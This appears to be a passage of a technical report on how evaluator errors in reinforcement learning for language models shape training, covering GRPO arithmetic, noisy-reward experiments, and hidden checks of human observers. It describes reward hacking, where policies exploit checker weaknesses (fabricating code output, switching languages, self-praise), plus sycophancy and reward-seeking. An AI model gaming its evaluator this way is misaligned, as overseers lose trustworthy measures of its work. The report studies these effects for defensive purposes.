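| 5% | 36% | 32% | 83% |
| 50% | 70% | 73% | 73% |
| 95% | 45% | 83% | 32% |

On prompts that the policy rarely answers well, false positives do the most damage, because most of the responses that earn a reward are bad. Once the policy usually succeeds, false negatives slow its learning more. This may explain why false positives did more harm than false negatives at equal $J$ in Rad and colleagues' experiments, where the policy initially solved only about 13% of the problems.

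Whether "rate, not fate" holds also depends on the training set-up. Many runs include a KL penalty, which pulls the policy back towards the model it started from. Rad and colleagues show that the policy settles where this pull balances the push from the rewards. A lower $J$ weakens the push, so the policy settles at a lower share of good responses, however long training continues. If $J$ is zero, the policy returns to its original success rate. If $J$ is negative, it ends up below that rate, though the penalty prevents a complete collapse.

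Since GRPO compares only responses to the same prompt, $J$ also has to be positive for each prompt. The policy can get worse on some prompts even when $J$ is positive on average. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that wrongly rejected 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest quarter of problems but 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter. The same verifier's false-positive rate reached 83% with a strong model. If both high rates applied to the same hard problems, $J$ would be −0.32 on those problems. This is only an illustration, because the two rates come from separate breakdowns.

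The derivation assumes that each response is either good or bad, that all bad responses are equally likely to earn credit, that groups are large, and that updates are small. The second assumption is the most likely to fail when the evaluator is a language model. With graded scores, the covariance between score and true quality within a group replaces $J$.

### What group comparison cancels

A change in leniency can cancel out when the verdicts are yes or no, just as a point added to every score in a group does. Suppose the evaluator's false-positive rate rises from 20% to 30% and its false-negative rate falls from 10% to zero. $J$ is still 0.7, and with half of the responses good, the advantage gap rises only from 1.41 to 1.47.

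The average reward, however, jumps from 0.55 to 0.65 with no change in the policy. With the original evaluator, the share of good responses would have to rise from 50% to 64% to produce the same increase. A developer who relied on the reward curve would mistake the change in the evaluator for substantial progress in the policy.

A shift in the evaluator's scores cancels out only if it applies to the whole group. Suppose four rollouts all deserve a 5, but two of them go to servers already running a new version of the evaluator that adds one point. The scores are then 6, 6, 5 and 5, and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1, so the policy learns from which server scored each rollout. Developers can prevent this by changing the evaluator only between training steps.

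### What group comparison amplifies

Dividing by the standard deviation puts every group's scores on the same scale, so if an evaluator starts using a wider range of scores, the change cancels out. But it also enlarges small, meaningless differences.

Suppose four rollouts are equally good and the evaluator scores them 7.02, 7.00, 7.00 and 6.98. The standard deviation is about 0.014, so the advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Scores of 7, 5, 5 and 3 produce the same advantages. Implementations add a small constant to the standard deviation, but this helps only if the standard deviation is about that small. Tiny differences are likely when the reward is a probability-weighted average of the possible scores, as in Liu and colleagues' work, because such rewards are rarely exactly equal.

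Yes-or-no verdicts produce a cruder version of the problem. If all eight rollouts in a group are good, a perfect evaluator would produce no update. If the evaluator wrongly rejects one, that rollout gets an advantage of −2.65 and the others get +0.38 each. With a false-negative rate of 10% and independent errors, about 57% of all-good groups contain at least one wrong rejection.

Within-prompt reliability shows how much of the update is noise. In any group with some spread in its scores, the average squared advantage is 1, and the share due to scoring noise is roughly one minus the reliability. If reliability falls from 0.50 to 0.17 because the rollouts have become more alike, as in the earlier example, this share rises from 50% to 83%.

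Random noise of this kind mostly cancels over many groups and mainly wastes training, but a small bias does not cancel. If an evaluator adds 0.02 points to longer answers, the bias has little influence while quality varies by several points. Once the rollouts are equally good, length alone can decide their order, and the policy gets a full-sized update towards longer answers. This becomes more likely late in a run. Rad and colleagues' model also predicts that training concentrates the policy on whichever kind of good answer was most common at the start, which leaves less real variation to compare.

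Algorithms differ in which of these effects they have:

| Method | Baseline | Does a uniform shift cancel? | Does small noise become a full-sized update? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Group mean, then division by the standard deviation | Yes | Yes |
| DAPO | As GRPO, but without groups whose rewards are all equal | Yes | Yes, unless the rewards are exactly equal |
| Dr. GRPO | Group mean only | Yes | No |
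| Leave-one-out | Mean of the other rollouts in the group | Yes | No |
| Learned critic | Prediction by a separate network | Only once the critic has caught up | No, unless a later step rescales the advantages |
| No baseline | None | No | No |

With Dr. GRPO, the gap between good and bad responses is exactly $J$, as Gupta and Joshi point out, so the example above gives 0.7 instead of 1.41. However, a stretched scale no longer cancels out.

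A uniform shift in scores does not cancel exactly in an algorithm with a learned critic. Suppose the critic has learned to expect a 5, and the evaluator becomes one point more lenient. Rollouts that would have scored 7, 5, 5 and 3 now score 8, 6, 6 and 4, and their advantages are +3, +1, +1 and −1 until the critic adjusts. The extra point goes to good and bad rollouts alike, so it mostly adds noise. Some implementations also subtract the average advantage of the whole batch, which removes most of a shift that affects every prompt equally. Pipelines that train only on responses above a fixed score lack this protection, because a more lenient evaluator lets worse responses into the training data.

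### Errors that repeat within a group

Averaging over several rollouts dilutes any single evaluator mistake only if the mistakes are independent, which limits a common argument for group comparison. Rollouts for the same prompt often share a format or a line of reasoning, so an evaluator that misreads one of them is likely to misread the others.

Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, measured this in 24,998 groups of eight answers to mathematics problems, all written by a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. Rule-based programs checked the answers. Errors within a group had an intraclass correlation of 0.53. The formula that gave 2.18 effective votes for Kohli's nine judges gives

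$$\frac{8}{1 + 7 \times 0.53} = 1.70$$

so for estimating an error rate, eight rollouts for one prompt are worth about 1.7 independent ones. Unlike Kohli's figure, this one describes a single checker that repeats its mistakes across a group.

The correlation varied with the form of the answer, from close to zero for answers with written units or a percent sign to 0.47 for fractions and 0.69 for square roots. A larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, had a higher overall correlation of 0.66, but Xin had collected only part of the planned data for it.

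Some of the correlation may come from differences in prompt difficulty. If a checker makes few mistakes on easy problems and many on hard ones, its errors will cluster by prompt even if they are independent within each one. Xin did not separate the two explanations. The figures are for rule-based checkers, and the errors of a language model evaluator that can read several notations may be less correlated.

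Shared errors are not always worse for the policy than independent ones. Suppose all eight rollouts are correct and the evaluator rejects any answer written as a fraction. If all eight use fractions, every reward is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. If four use fractions and four use decimals, the fraction answers get an advantage of −1 and the decimal answers +1, so the policy learns to avoid fractions. The distortion is largest when the group is evenly split on the feature that triggers the error.

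Xin argues that adding more checkers won't solve the problem, because the correlation comes from the group. That seems too pessimistic, since a second checker that reads fractions correctly would reduce this particular error. If the correlation is 0.53, eight rollouts from each of 100 prompts give an auditor about as much information about the error rate as 170 rollouts from 170 different prompts. An auditor who only wants the overall error rate should spread the sample over many prompts. Measuring within-prompt reliability still requires several rollouts from each prompt.

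### When J changes during a run

The equation for the speed of learning applies at each moment, so its error rates can change over time. Rad and colleagues note this but kept the rates fixed in their experiments.

Suppose $J$ falls steadily from 0.7 to −0.3 over 1,000 steps. It reaches zero at step 700, after which the average update makes good responses rarer. A check before training would have measured $J$ at 0.7 and approved the evaluator. The average of $J$ over the whole run is also positive, at 0.2.

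If $\sigma$ depended only on the policy, the last 300 steps would exactly undo the progress of the 300 before them, leaving the policy at step 1,000 as good as it was at step 400. The best policy would be the one at step 700, but a developer would need estimates of $J$ during the run to know this.

The average reward may not reveal the reversal. This decline in $J$ could come from the false-positive rate rising from 20% to 80% and the false-negative rate rising from 10% to 50%. In that case, the evaluator at step 700 passes 62% of good responses and 62% of bad ones, so the average reward is 0.62 whatever the policy writes. At the start, it was 0.55 if half of the responses were good. After step 700, bad responses earn more than good ones, so a worse policy gets a higher reward.

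Repeated checks would reveal the decline well before step 700. At step 500, $J$ would be 0.2, and a sample of 100 good and 100 bad responses with trusted labels would estimate it with a standard error of about 0.07. The same sample would be too small to show precisely when the reversal happens, because it could not reliably distinguish a $J$ of 0.05 from −0.05.

### An error that the policy can exploit

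$J$ can also turn negative without any change in the evaluator. Suppose the policy writes three types of response to a prompt. Half of the responses are correct and earn 0.9 on average, because the evaluator rejects one in ten. Another 49% are plainly wrong and earn 0.1 on average. The remaining 1% are also wrong but earn 1.0, because they contain a feature the evaluator always accepts, such as a confident closing statement that the answer is verified.

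Replicator dynamics, which biologists use to model competition between types in a population, describe what happens next. Each type grows at a rate equal to its reward minus the current average:

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = x_i(r_i - \bar r) \qquad \text{so} \qquad x_i(t) \propto x_i(0)\,e^{r_i t}$$

Here $x_i$ is the share of type $i$ and $r_i$ is its reward. If type $i$ earns one point more reward than another type, the ratio of its share to the other's grows by a factor of about 2.7 in one unit of time.

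| Time | Correct | Plainly wrong | Wrong with the feature | Average reward | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 49% | 1% | 0.509 | 0.78 |
| 6.6 | 96% | 0.5% | 4% | 0.900 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 95% | 0.03% | 5% | 0.905 | −0.09 |
| 39 | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0.950 | −0.10 |
| 60 | 11% | 0% | 89% | 0.989 | −0.10 |

At first, training almost eliminates the plainly wrong responses, and accuracy rises to 96%. The wrong responses that remain are mostly those with the feature, so the false-positive rate climbs from 12% to nearly 100%, even though the evaluator would still give each response the same reward as at the start. Accuracy peaks exactly when $J$ reaches zero, then falls slowly because the feature earns only 0.1 points more than a correct answer. The average reward rises throughout training.

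The time at which the feature overtakes correct answers is the logarithm of their starting ratio divided by the difference in reward:

$$\frac{\ln(0.50/0.01)}{1.0 - 0.9} = 39$$

Halving the feature's lead to 0.05 points doubles the takeover time from 39 to 78. Making the feature a hundred times rarer only raises it from 39 to about 85, so rarity offers little protection in a long run. But a feature can't spread if it never occurs, and one that appears in a billionth of responses would probably never turn up in a run of 9.8 million rollouts.

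In the experiments that Gupta and Joshi survey, the loss of accuracy tracked the product of the feature's extra reward and its initial frequency. The model is consistent with this early on, when that product determines how fast the feature's share grows. Over longer periods, the extra reward matters more than the initial frequency.

In this model, removing the evaluator's false negatives would be enough to prevent the takeover, although developers who worry about exploitation naturally concentrate on false positives. If the evaluator credited every correct response, correct answers would also earn 1.0, so the feature would have no advantage over them and its share would level off at about 2%.

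The model makes the strong assumptions that answer types and their rewards are fixed and that the policy produces infinitely many rollouts between tiny updates. It also leaves out correct answers that contain the feature. If these also started at 1%, they would stay as common as the wrong answers that contain it, and accuracy would eventually settle at 50%.

The times in the table are also not training steps. Rad and colleagues derive the replicator equation for an idealised update that stays close to the previous policy. Their equation for plain GRPO multiplies each type's push by its current share, so a type that starts at 1% would spread much more slowly. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the speed but not the order of events. What a real language model learns on one prompt can carry over to thousands of others, so the feature could spread much faster than in a model of a single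 prompt.

### How unrewarded traits spread

A trait can also become more common without earning any reward of its own, as long as it tends to appear in responses that do. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. For a trait that anyone can identify from the text alone, the change in its average level over one update is

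$$\Delta T = \text{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

where $s$ is how strongly a response shows the trait and $\omega$ is the response's probability after the update divided by its probability before it.

A trait that is more common in good responses can spread during training even if the evaluator makes no mistakes and ignores the trait, so its spread is not by itself evidence of an evaluator error. Suppose half of the responses are good, and 60% of the good responses and 40% of the bad ones use bullet points. If an update multiplies the probability of each good response by 1.1 and of each bad one by 0.9, the share with bullet points rises from 50% to 51%.

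Suppose the evaluator also scores bad responses with bullet points too highly, so that their probability stays the same while that of other bad responses falls further. The share of all responses with bullet points rises to 53%. Among bad responses, it rises from 40% to 44%, instead of staying at 40% as it would under the perfect evaluator. An auditor with trusted labels can therefore look for traits that are becoming more common among bad responses. Such a rise is a reason to investigate but not proof of an error, because the policy may carry a trait over from its good responses to its bad ones.

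Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. They trained a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on multiple-choice arithmetic in which the prompt suggested an answer, and rewarded only correctness. The suggestion was right between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the run. They then measured how far wrong suggestions swayed the model on 512 separate questions, and the equation's estimates closely matched the measured changes. The equation is true by definition once the probabilities before and after an update are known, so the match shows only that a modest sample of responses is enough to estimate the change. The equation can't be used to predict before training which traits will spread.

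In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij of Apollo Research and colleagues there and at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research introduce Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. They predict that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model, in which even a strategy that is very rare at the start can come to dominate if training is varied enough.

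These researchers worry about reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what will score well instead of how to do the task. Training on more kinds of task may limit narrow tricks but strengthen the incentive for reward-seeking. If a run includes 50 kinds of task and the evaluator has a different weakness on each, a trick that exploits one weakness raises scores on only one kind of task, while a habit of working out what the evaluator rewards could raise scores on all 50.

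Evidence that reinforcement learning increases reward-seeking is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that reward-seeking increased in an OpenAI model during training, but *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) did not find this effect in a small replication with the open model Olmo 3.

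## What training runs with known evaluator errors show

Researchers can measure how evaluator errors affect a policy by training it on a task that has a reliable checker and corrupting some of the checker's verdicts. They then test the policy with the uncorrupted checker and compare it with a second policy trained without the corruption. The difference between the two comes from the errors, apart from chance variation between runs.

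### Random errors

To test their theory, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open-weight model, to write Python programs, using unit tests as the checker and no KL penalty. They flipped the checker's verdicts at random at fixed rates, trained for 1,410 steps, and ran each setting five times. Before training, the policy solved 12.8% of the validation problems.

| $J$ | False positives | False negatives | Solved after training |
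|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

Learning reversed near a $J$ of zero, where the theory predicts it should. The experiment doesn't show whether noise only slows learning, because the policies with noisy rewards were still behind when training stopped. The collapse at a $J$ of −0.1 may also be exaggerated, because the training software gave no reward to responses that hit the length limit. A failing policy may write longer responses, so the true $J$ was possibly lower than −0.1.

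In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) varied how the errors were distributed. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 simple Python problems with three unit tests each, and the reward was the share of tests passed. With correct rewards, the average score on the validation problems rose from 0.487 to 0.884. Flipping all the test results of a random 10% of responses lowered the final score to 0.863, and flipping a random 10% of individual test results lowered it to 0.852. Flipping the results of every response in a random 10% of groups left the score almost unchanged, at 0.883. Flipping 30% of groups lowered it by only about 0.02, but the loss became substantial at 40%.

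Flipping a whole group reverses all its advantages. If this happens to 30% of groups, the other 70% outweigh them, and the average update keeps its direction but only 40% of its strength. A group in which every response is equally good still produces no update when the whole group is flipped, but if only one of its responses is flipped, that response gets a large negative advantage. This probably explains much of the difference, since a policy that solves most problems produces many such groups.

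The reassuring 30% figure therefore comes from an unusual kind of error. An evaluator that gives different verdicts on repeated calls errs on one response at a time, so the losses of two to three points at 10% are a better guide, though they come from only two runs per setting. Plesner and colleagues also drew new flips each time a problem came up, so their checker was not consistently wrong on particular problems. They say their results do not establish a general tolerance threshold.

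Other experiments at similar or lower values of $J$ had very different results. *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2025) flipped the rewards for whole mathematics questions. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) flipped the rewards of individual responses. The figures for Lv and colleagues come from Gupta and Joshi's survey.

| Study | Policy and task | Flipped rewards | $J$ | Without errors | With errors |
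|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plesner and colleagues | Qwen3 8B, Python | 30% of groups | 0.4 | 0.890 | 0.870 |
| Lv and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 40% of questions | 0.2 | 75.9% | 72.0% |
| Lv and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 30% of questions | 0.4 | not given | collapse |
| El Mansouri and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, mathematics | 30% of bad and 40% of good responses | 0.3 | 52.2% | 24.9% |
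| El Mansouri and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B, mathematics | 30% of bad and 40% of good responses | 0.3 | 52.8% | 52.6% |

Some of this comes from the training set-up. El Mansouri and colleagues used a KL penalty, which in theory lowers the final accuracy of a policy trained with noisy rewards. Gupta and Joshi report that El Mansouri and colleagues also left out ratio clipping, which limits how far one update can change the policy, and that restoring it in a short test recovered about six points.

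Qwen3-4B lost 27 points and Llama-3.2-3B almost none in the same set-up, so the set-up can't explain the difference. Perhaps the Llama model had little to lose because it gained little from training. It also lost less at a $J$ of 0.3 than at 0.7 (0.2 points compared with 1.8), so differences of a point or two in these experiments are probably due to chance.

### Errors tied to a feature of the response

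A policy can learn which features of a response an evaluator consistently misjudges, but it can't learn to cause or avoid random errors. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted consistent errors in a checker for sums of three to six decimal numbers. They trained two open models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps. With a perfect checker, both models rose from about 20% to about 90% correct.

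| Planted error | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rejects correct answers that contain a common formatting symbol | Delay |
| Rejects correct answers written in English | Longer delay |
| Accepts wrong answers close to the correct one | Plateau |
| Accepts close answers only if they are too high, or only if they are too low | Worse than accepting both |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | Plateau |
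| Accepts any response containing "python" | Collapse |

The false negatives only delayed learning, even when the checker rejected nearly every correct answer at the start. But the policies learned strange ways around the rule against English. Qwen answered in Chinese, and OLMo inserted repetitive English words that confused the language detector. An accuracy curve would show that both had recovered, but not that Qwen had switched languages.

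False positives did more lasting damage. When the checker accepted close answers, its false-positive rate rose to nearly 100% by about step 50. Almost every response then earned full reward, so training no longer pushed the policy toward more precise answers.

The two keywords led to different outcomes because they affected the rest of the answer differently. The policy rewarded for "Certainly" opened with the word and then mostly worked through the sum properly. The policy rewarded for "python" wrote something that looked like Python code and made up the code's output, giving −33.05 for a sum that comes to 79.637. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 85.6% with a perfect checker, 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python".

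Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with a quantity they call conditional advantage. It is the average advantage that responses with the feature would get from a perfect checker. Suppose half of all responses are correct, so that correct ones get +1 and wrong ones −1. If 70% of the responses with the feature are correct, its conditional advantage is +0.4, and if 30% are, it is −0.4. They then used a variety of three-token phrases as triggers, with one training run for each, and found this general pattern:

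| Phrase before training | Tends to occur in better responses | Tends to occur in worse responses |
|---|---|---|
| Common | Plateau | Collapse |
| Rare | Spreads, then plateau | Fades, with little effect |

The collapse with "python" also shows a limit of the simple model of an exploitable feature. In that model, removing all false negatives was enough to prevent a takeover, but here the feature took over even though the checker accepted every correct answer. One likely reason is that the same trick works on every problem, while the policy has to work out each correct answer separately.

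### Biases planted in a rubric judge

Sums have exact answers, so these results may not carry over to rubrics. The closest test is in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, which uses a testbed called CHERRL. One judge scored each response against a rubric, and a second judge added a bonus of 0.5 if the response had one chosen feature. The four features tested were specific words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a particular format. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with each bonus on instruction-following tasks and separately on medical questions, for a total of eight runs.

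Exploitation counted as having started once the gap between the scores with and without the bonus and the share of high-scoring responses with the feature had each passed a threshold. On the instruction-following tasks, it began at step 116 for the specific words, 301 for the format and 478 for self-praise. On the medical questions, exploitation of three features began at steps 68, 91 and 460. The policy never exploited the blessing phrases on the instruction-following tasks or the format on the medical questions, possibly because it hardly ever produced them. It might have found them in a longer run.

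How often a feature occurred in good responses during the first 60 steps predicted how soon the policy exploited it. The bonus was the same size in every run, so it can't explain the differences in timing. The researchers measured how common each feature was in good responses with an odds ratio, which is above 1 if the feature is more common in successful responses than in unsuccessful ones. On the instruction-following tasks, the ratios were 1.09 for the specific words, 0.86 for the format and 0.53 for self-praise, and the policy exploited the bias with the highest ratio first. The order was the same on the medical questions. There were only three runs per task, but the result agrees with the arithmetic experiments, in which phrases that accompanied good responses spread even if they were rare at first.

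After that, habits spread faster when the policy could produce them easily. When the researchers asked Qwen3-4B for each feature, it produced three of them at least 95% of the time but the format only 66% of the time. The format was also the only exploited feature whose use grew slowly.

The damage was clearest in tests of the skill the policy was being trained on. On an instruction-following benchmark, Qwen3-4B scored 31.7 before training, 33.3 after training without a bias, and between 23.7 and 27.3 after training with one. On the medical benchmark, two of the three policies that exploited a bias ended slightly above their starting score of 42.8, but below the 47.4 reached without a bias. The third, trained with the self-praise bonus, fell to 36.1. This damage might not have shown up on a general benchmark. On Arena-Hard, the policy that learned self-praise in the instruction-following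 run scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 for the policy trained without a bias.

### Wrong labels that match the policy's mistakes

An evaluator might also make the same mistakes as the policy, for example because both come from one model family and share a misconception. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) reports the closest experiment, which trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems with the model's own wrong answers marked as correct.

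Zhu and Kang were responding to *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), which reported large gains from rewards with little or no relation to correctness. They checked 20 of the supposedly wrong labels in that study's dataset and found that eight were correct. A fuller check, mostly by language models, removed 16.4% of the dataset and left 12,769 problems.

When every label was wrong, the policy scored 9.0 points lower on the MATH-500 benchmark than with correct labels, and 8.5 to 10.0 points lower on competition problems. It did about as well as a policy rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. Yet its average reward was 149% higher than with correct labels, because it could easily reproduce its own mistakes.

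*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* points out that a wrong label can affect training only if the policy sometimes gives the answer that matches it. When Zhu and Kang trained on random labels, which the policy would rarely match, accuracy still fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model's. This may be partly because computing advantages involves dividing by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. In their groups of 16, a single response that matches the label by chance gets an advantage of +3.87, so training strongly reinforces it.

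They also studied errors that people had made. In a sample of 600 questions from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries, they found and corrected mistakes in 62% of the answers. Five models trained on the original answers were 5% to 12% less accurate than the same models trained on the corrected ones.

### "Good enough" and "destructive"

Gupta and Joshi attribute the apparent conflict between these studies to the kind of error, which was random flips in one case and labels that follow the model's own mistakes in the other. Their explanation is correct, but at moderate error rates the results are also closer than the titles suggest. In Zhu and Kang's experiments, 10% wrong labels lowered scores by 1.5 points, and 50% wrong labels lowered them by a little over three points on MATH-500. In Plesner and colleagues' experiments, flipping 10% of responses or test results lowered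 scores by two to three points. The tasks and measures differ, but these results don't suggest that labels matching the policy's mistakes do far more harm than random flips at the same rate.

At very high error rates, wrong answer keys do less harm than flipped rewards. Flipping every reward would give a $J$ of −1 and train the policy to be wrong, whereas a wrong answer key rewards only the responses that match one wrong answer. Zhu and Kang's policy still did better than the untrained model when given a single attempt at each problem, but worse when given several.

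### Whether structure matters more than rate

Gupta and Joshi conclude from their 58 studies that the structure of an error matters more than its rate. The best evidence comes from two checkers that accepted close answers, one on both sides of the correct answer and the other on only one side. The one-sided checker made errors on a strictly smaller set of responses but trained worse policies, probably because it pushed their estimates consistently too high or too low. The checker that rejected English also supports this conclusion, because it was wrong about almost every correct answer at first but only delayed learning.

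When errors have the same structure, their rate still matters a lot. Rad and colleagues changed only the rates of random errors, and their results ranged from steady improvement to collapse. The policy can matter just as much. El Mansouri and colleagues trained two models with identical errors and got different outcomes. Gupta and Joshi also list the policy's existing tendencies, the training budget, the regularisation and the supply of legitimate reward among the factors that decide the outcome.

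Their claim is also hard to use in advance. They call a false positive exploitable if the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it, and developers may not find that out until it has happened. Developers could use conditional advantage and the odds ratio to detect the problem earlier, but they would need to know which feature to look for.

### What the experiments leave out

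Almost none of the evidence comes from runs like those developers use for open-ended tasks. Of the 46 studies in the survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model, and most of the tasks are mathematical. This is a problem because some Qwen models can improve on older mathematics benchmarks with almost any reward. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards, but did little for Llama models.

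*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) suggests that the Qwen model had already seen MATH-500. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, while Llama-3.1-8B managed 3.8%. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards produced steady improvement. Random rewards made training unstable, and inverted rewards quickly ruined the policy. Researchers still dispute why random rewards produced gains, but high scores on MATH-500 are weak evidence that a Qwen model tolerates reward errors.

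The runs were also short. Egashira and colleagues trained on 128,000 rollouts and Rad and colleagues on about 164,000, each less than 2% of the 9.8 million in the run by Liu and colleagues described at the start of this report. In the CHERRL runs, the policy didn't begin exploiting one bias until step 478, so the bias would have seemed harmless in a slightly shorter experiment.

No published experiment appears to have changed an evaluator's error rate on a schedule during a run, which would be the most direct test of drift. In the closest experiment, Egashira and colleagues alternated between a faulty checker and a perfect one. Using the perfect checker on one step in ten was mostly enough to turn a plateau into a delay, but preventing a collapse required using it on every second step. They were testing a remedy, and they switched back and forth between checkers instead of making one gradually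 worse, so we can learn little from their results about a slow decline.

Unplanned response shift occurred in the runs where the checker used a fixed rule that accepted close answers.

### How much error a run can tolerate

For random errors on individual responses, the experiments with a $J$ of 0.7 to 0.8 are the most useful, because a reasonably good evaluator might have a value in that range. Rad and colleagues found a loss of about two points, which was more than a quarter of everything their policy had to gain. Plesner and colleagues found a loss of two to three points. El Mansouri and colleagues found losses ranging from 1.8 points with Llama-3.2-3B to 12.8 with Qwen3-4B. A developer can plan for a loss of a few points but shouldn't rely on that estimate without a trial. One option is to train the intended policy on a task with a reliable checker, randomly flip some of the checker's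 verdicts, and measure how much accuracy the policy loses.

Replacing the checker with a language model can reduce performance much more. When Plesner and colleagues had models predict whether each program would pass its tests, training with a 30-billion-parameter judge reached a best validation score of 0.871, and training with a 4-billion-parameter judge reached 0.704. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which judges that were at most 81% accurate made the policy worse than before training, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. But 92% is not a safe minimum for rubric scoring. Gaps in the rubric still harmed Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run, although its evaluator's agreement with stronger models was about that high.

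These experiments do not support tolerating any undeserved credit for a feature the policy can learn to produce. A complete collapse was possible even when the initial false-positive rate was close to zero. It is sensible to assume that, over a long run, the policy will learn to exploit any such feature that already appears occasionally, especially in good responses.

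## Checking evaluators without changing how they behave

An error rate measured during a check is only useful if the evaluator behaves the same way when nobody is checking. In the early 1970s, psychologists found that trained human observers often behaved differently when they weren't being checked. Their experiments are a large part of the case for hidden checks. They also raise the question of which signs of a check a language model evaluator could react to.

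### Observers who thought checking had ended

Reid's *Reliability assessment of observation data* (1970) found that every observer was markedly less accurate when they thought nobody could check their accuracy than when they knew someone was checking it. The observers had trained for a median of six hours on a code with 33 categories. Their agreement with the correct codes fell by an average of 25 percentage points between the end of training and the first day of hidden checks.

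Reid and DeMaster, in *The Efficacy of the Spot-Check Procedure in Maintaining the Reliability of Data* (1972), repeated the test with two students who watched preschool children at play. After the students' training, the researchers told them they would now watch different children, so nobody could check their accuracy. In fact, both students watched the same child at the same time for the last three observations each day. Their agreement fell from 82% on the last day of training to 27% the next day, and stayed between 23% and 42% for nine more days.

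Two other pairs knew when each of their occasional checks would happen. They agreed on 76% and 72% of entries on the two check days, but on 57% to 66% on other days. One day, all four happened to attend a psychology lecture that described Reid's experiment. Their agreement nearly returned to the training standard later that day, then fell again the next day.

Taplin and Reid (1973), in *Effects of Instructional Set and Experimenter Influence On Observer Reliability*, had 18 observers code a video of mothers and children, one new five-minute segment a day. The observers trained until they matched at least 70% of the prepared codes on two consecutive days. The researchers then led six to expect no checks, six to expect checks on a random fifth of their work, and six to expect checks only on days announced in advance, but secretly checked everyone every day.

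Average agreement fell immediately, from 81% in the last training session to 65% in the first session afterwards, and then varied between 57% and 71%. The three groups did not differ significantly, so the prospect of a random check didn't clearly help. However, six people per group is too few to rule out a modest benefit. In the group with announced checks, agreement rose significantly on the days of those checks.

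The initial drop could have other causes. The trainers stopped giving feedback when the open checks ended, and each session used new material. Agreement was lower on segments with more varied behaviour (*r* = −0.52), so some observers may have qualified on easy segments. The rise on announced check days is better evidence of reactivity, because the observers got no feedback then either, and the other two groups showed no significant rise in the same sessions.

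In *Measuring the Reliability of Observational Data*, Romanczyk, Kent and colleagues (1973) found that observers also adapt to whoever checks them. Two assessors each used their own version of the same coding scheme. When observers knew which assessor would check their work, they agreed more with that assessor than with the other. Their agreement with both was substantially lower when they didn't know about the check.

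The size of the effect varies a lot. Wildman's *A Comparison of Two Training Procedures for Maintaining Inter-Rater Reliability*, a master's thesis from the 1970s, found a gap of only about five points.

| Study | Observers | Agreement with | Known checks | Hidden checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taplin and Reid | 18 | Prepared codes | 81% | 65% |
| Reid and DeMaster, no checks expected | 2 | Each other | 82% | 27% |
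| Reid and DeMaster, announced checks | 4 | Each other | 72% and 76% | 57% to 66% |
| Wildman | 16 | Each other | 68% | 64% |

Agreement between two observers tends to fall further than agreement with a standard, because both observers can make mistakes. If each gets 65% of entries right and their errors are independent, both are right on only 42%. The most extreme figure, 27%, also comes from a single pair of observers.

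Still, all these studies support checks that are both hidden and random. A random check that observers know about in advance may not improve their work, but unlike an announced check, it measures their ordinary work.

### Expectations and shared habits

In Taplin and Reid's experiment, a professor and two graduate students each trained six observers. The professor's group was less reliable throughout. The professor had run the original experiment on declining reliability, and Taplin and Reid suggest that the observers may have picked up the expectation that they would get worse, but this is a guess because the comparison included only one professor.

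Blinding, the standard protection against expectations, means hiding from the scorer which group each item belongs to. Ideally, the scorer also doesn't know what the researchers expect to find. *Evidence of Experimental Bias in the Life Sciences* points out that an ornithologist who knows which birds received testosterone might see more aggression in them.

Clinical trials provide the most evidence on blinding. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* (2016) combined four comparisons of trials with and without blinded assessors and found no average difference in treatment effects, but these comparisons mixed objective and subjective outcomes. For subjective yes-or-no outcomes, one comparison found that odds ratios in unblinded trials were 0.64 times those in blinded trials, which made treatments look better than they were. *The impact of blinding on trial results*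 (2023) also concludes, from comparisons within the same trials, that unblinded assessors probably overestimate benefits.

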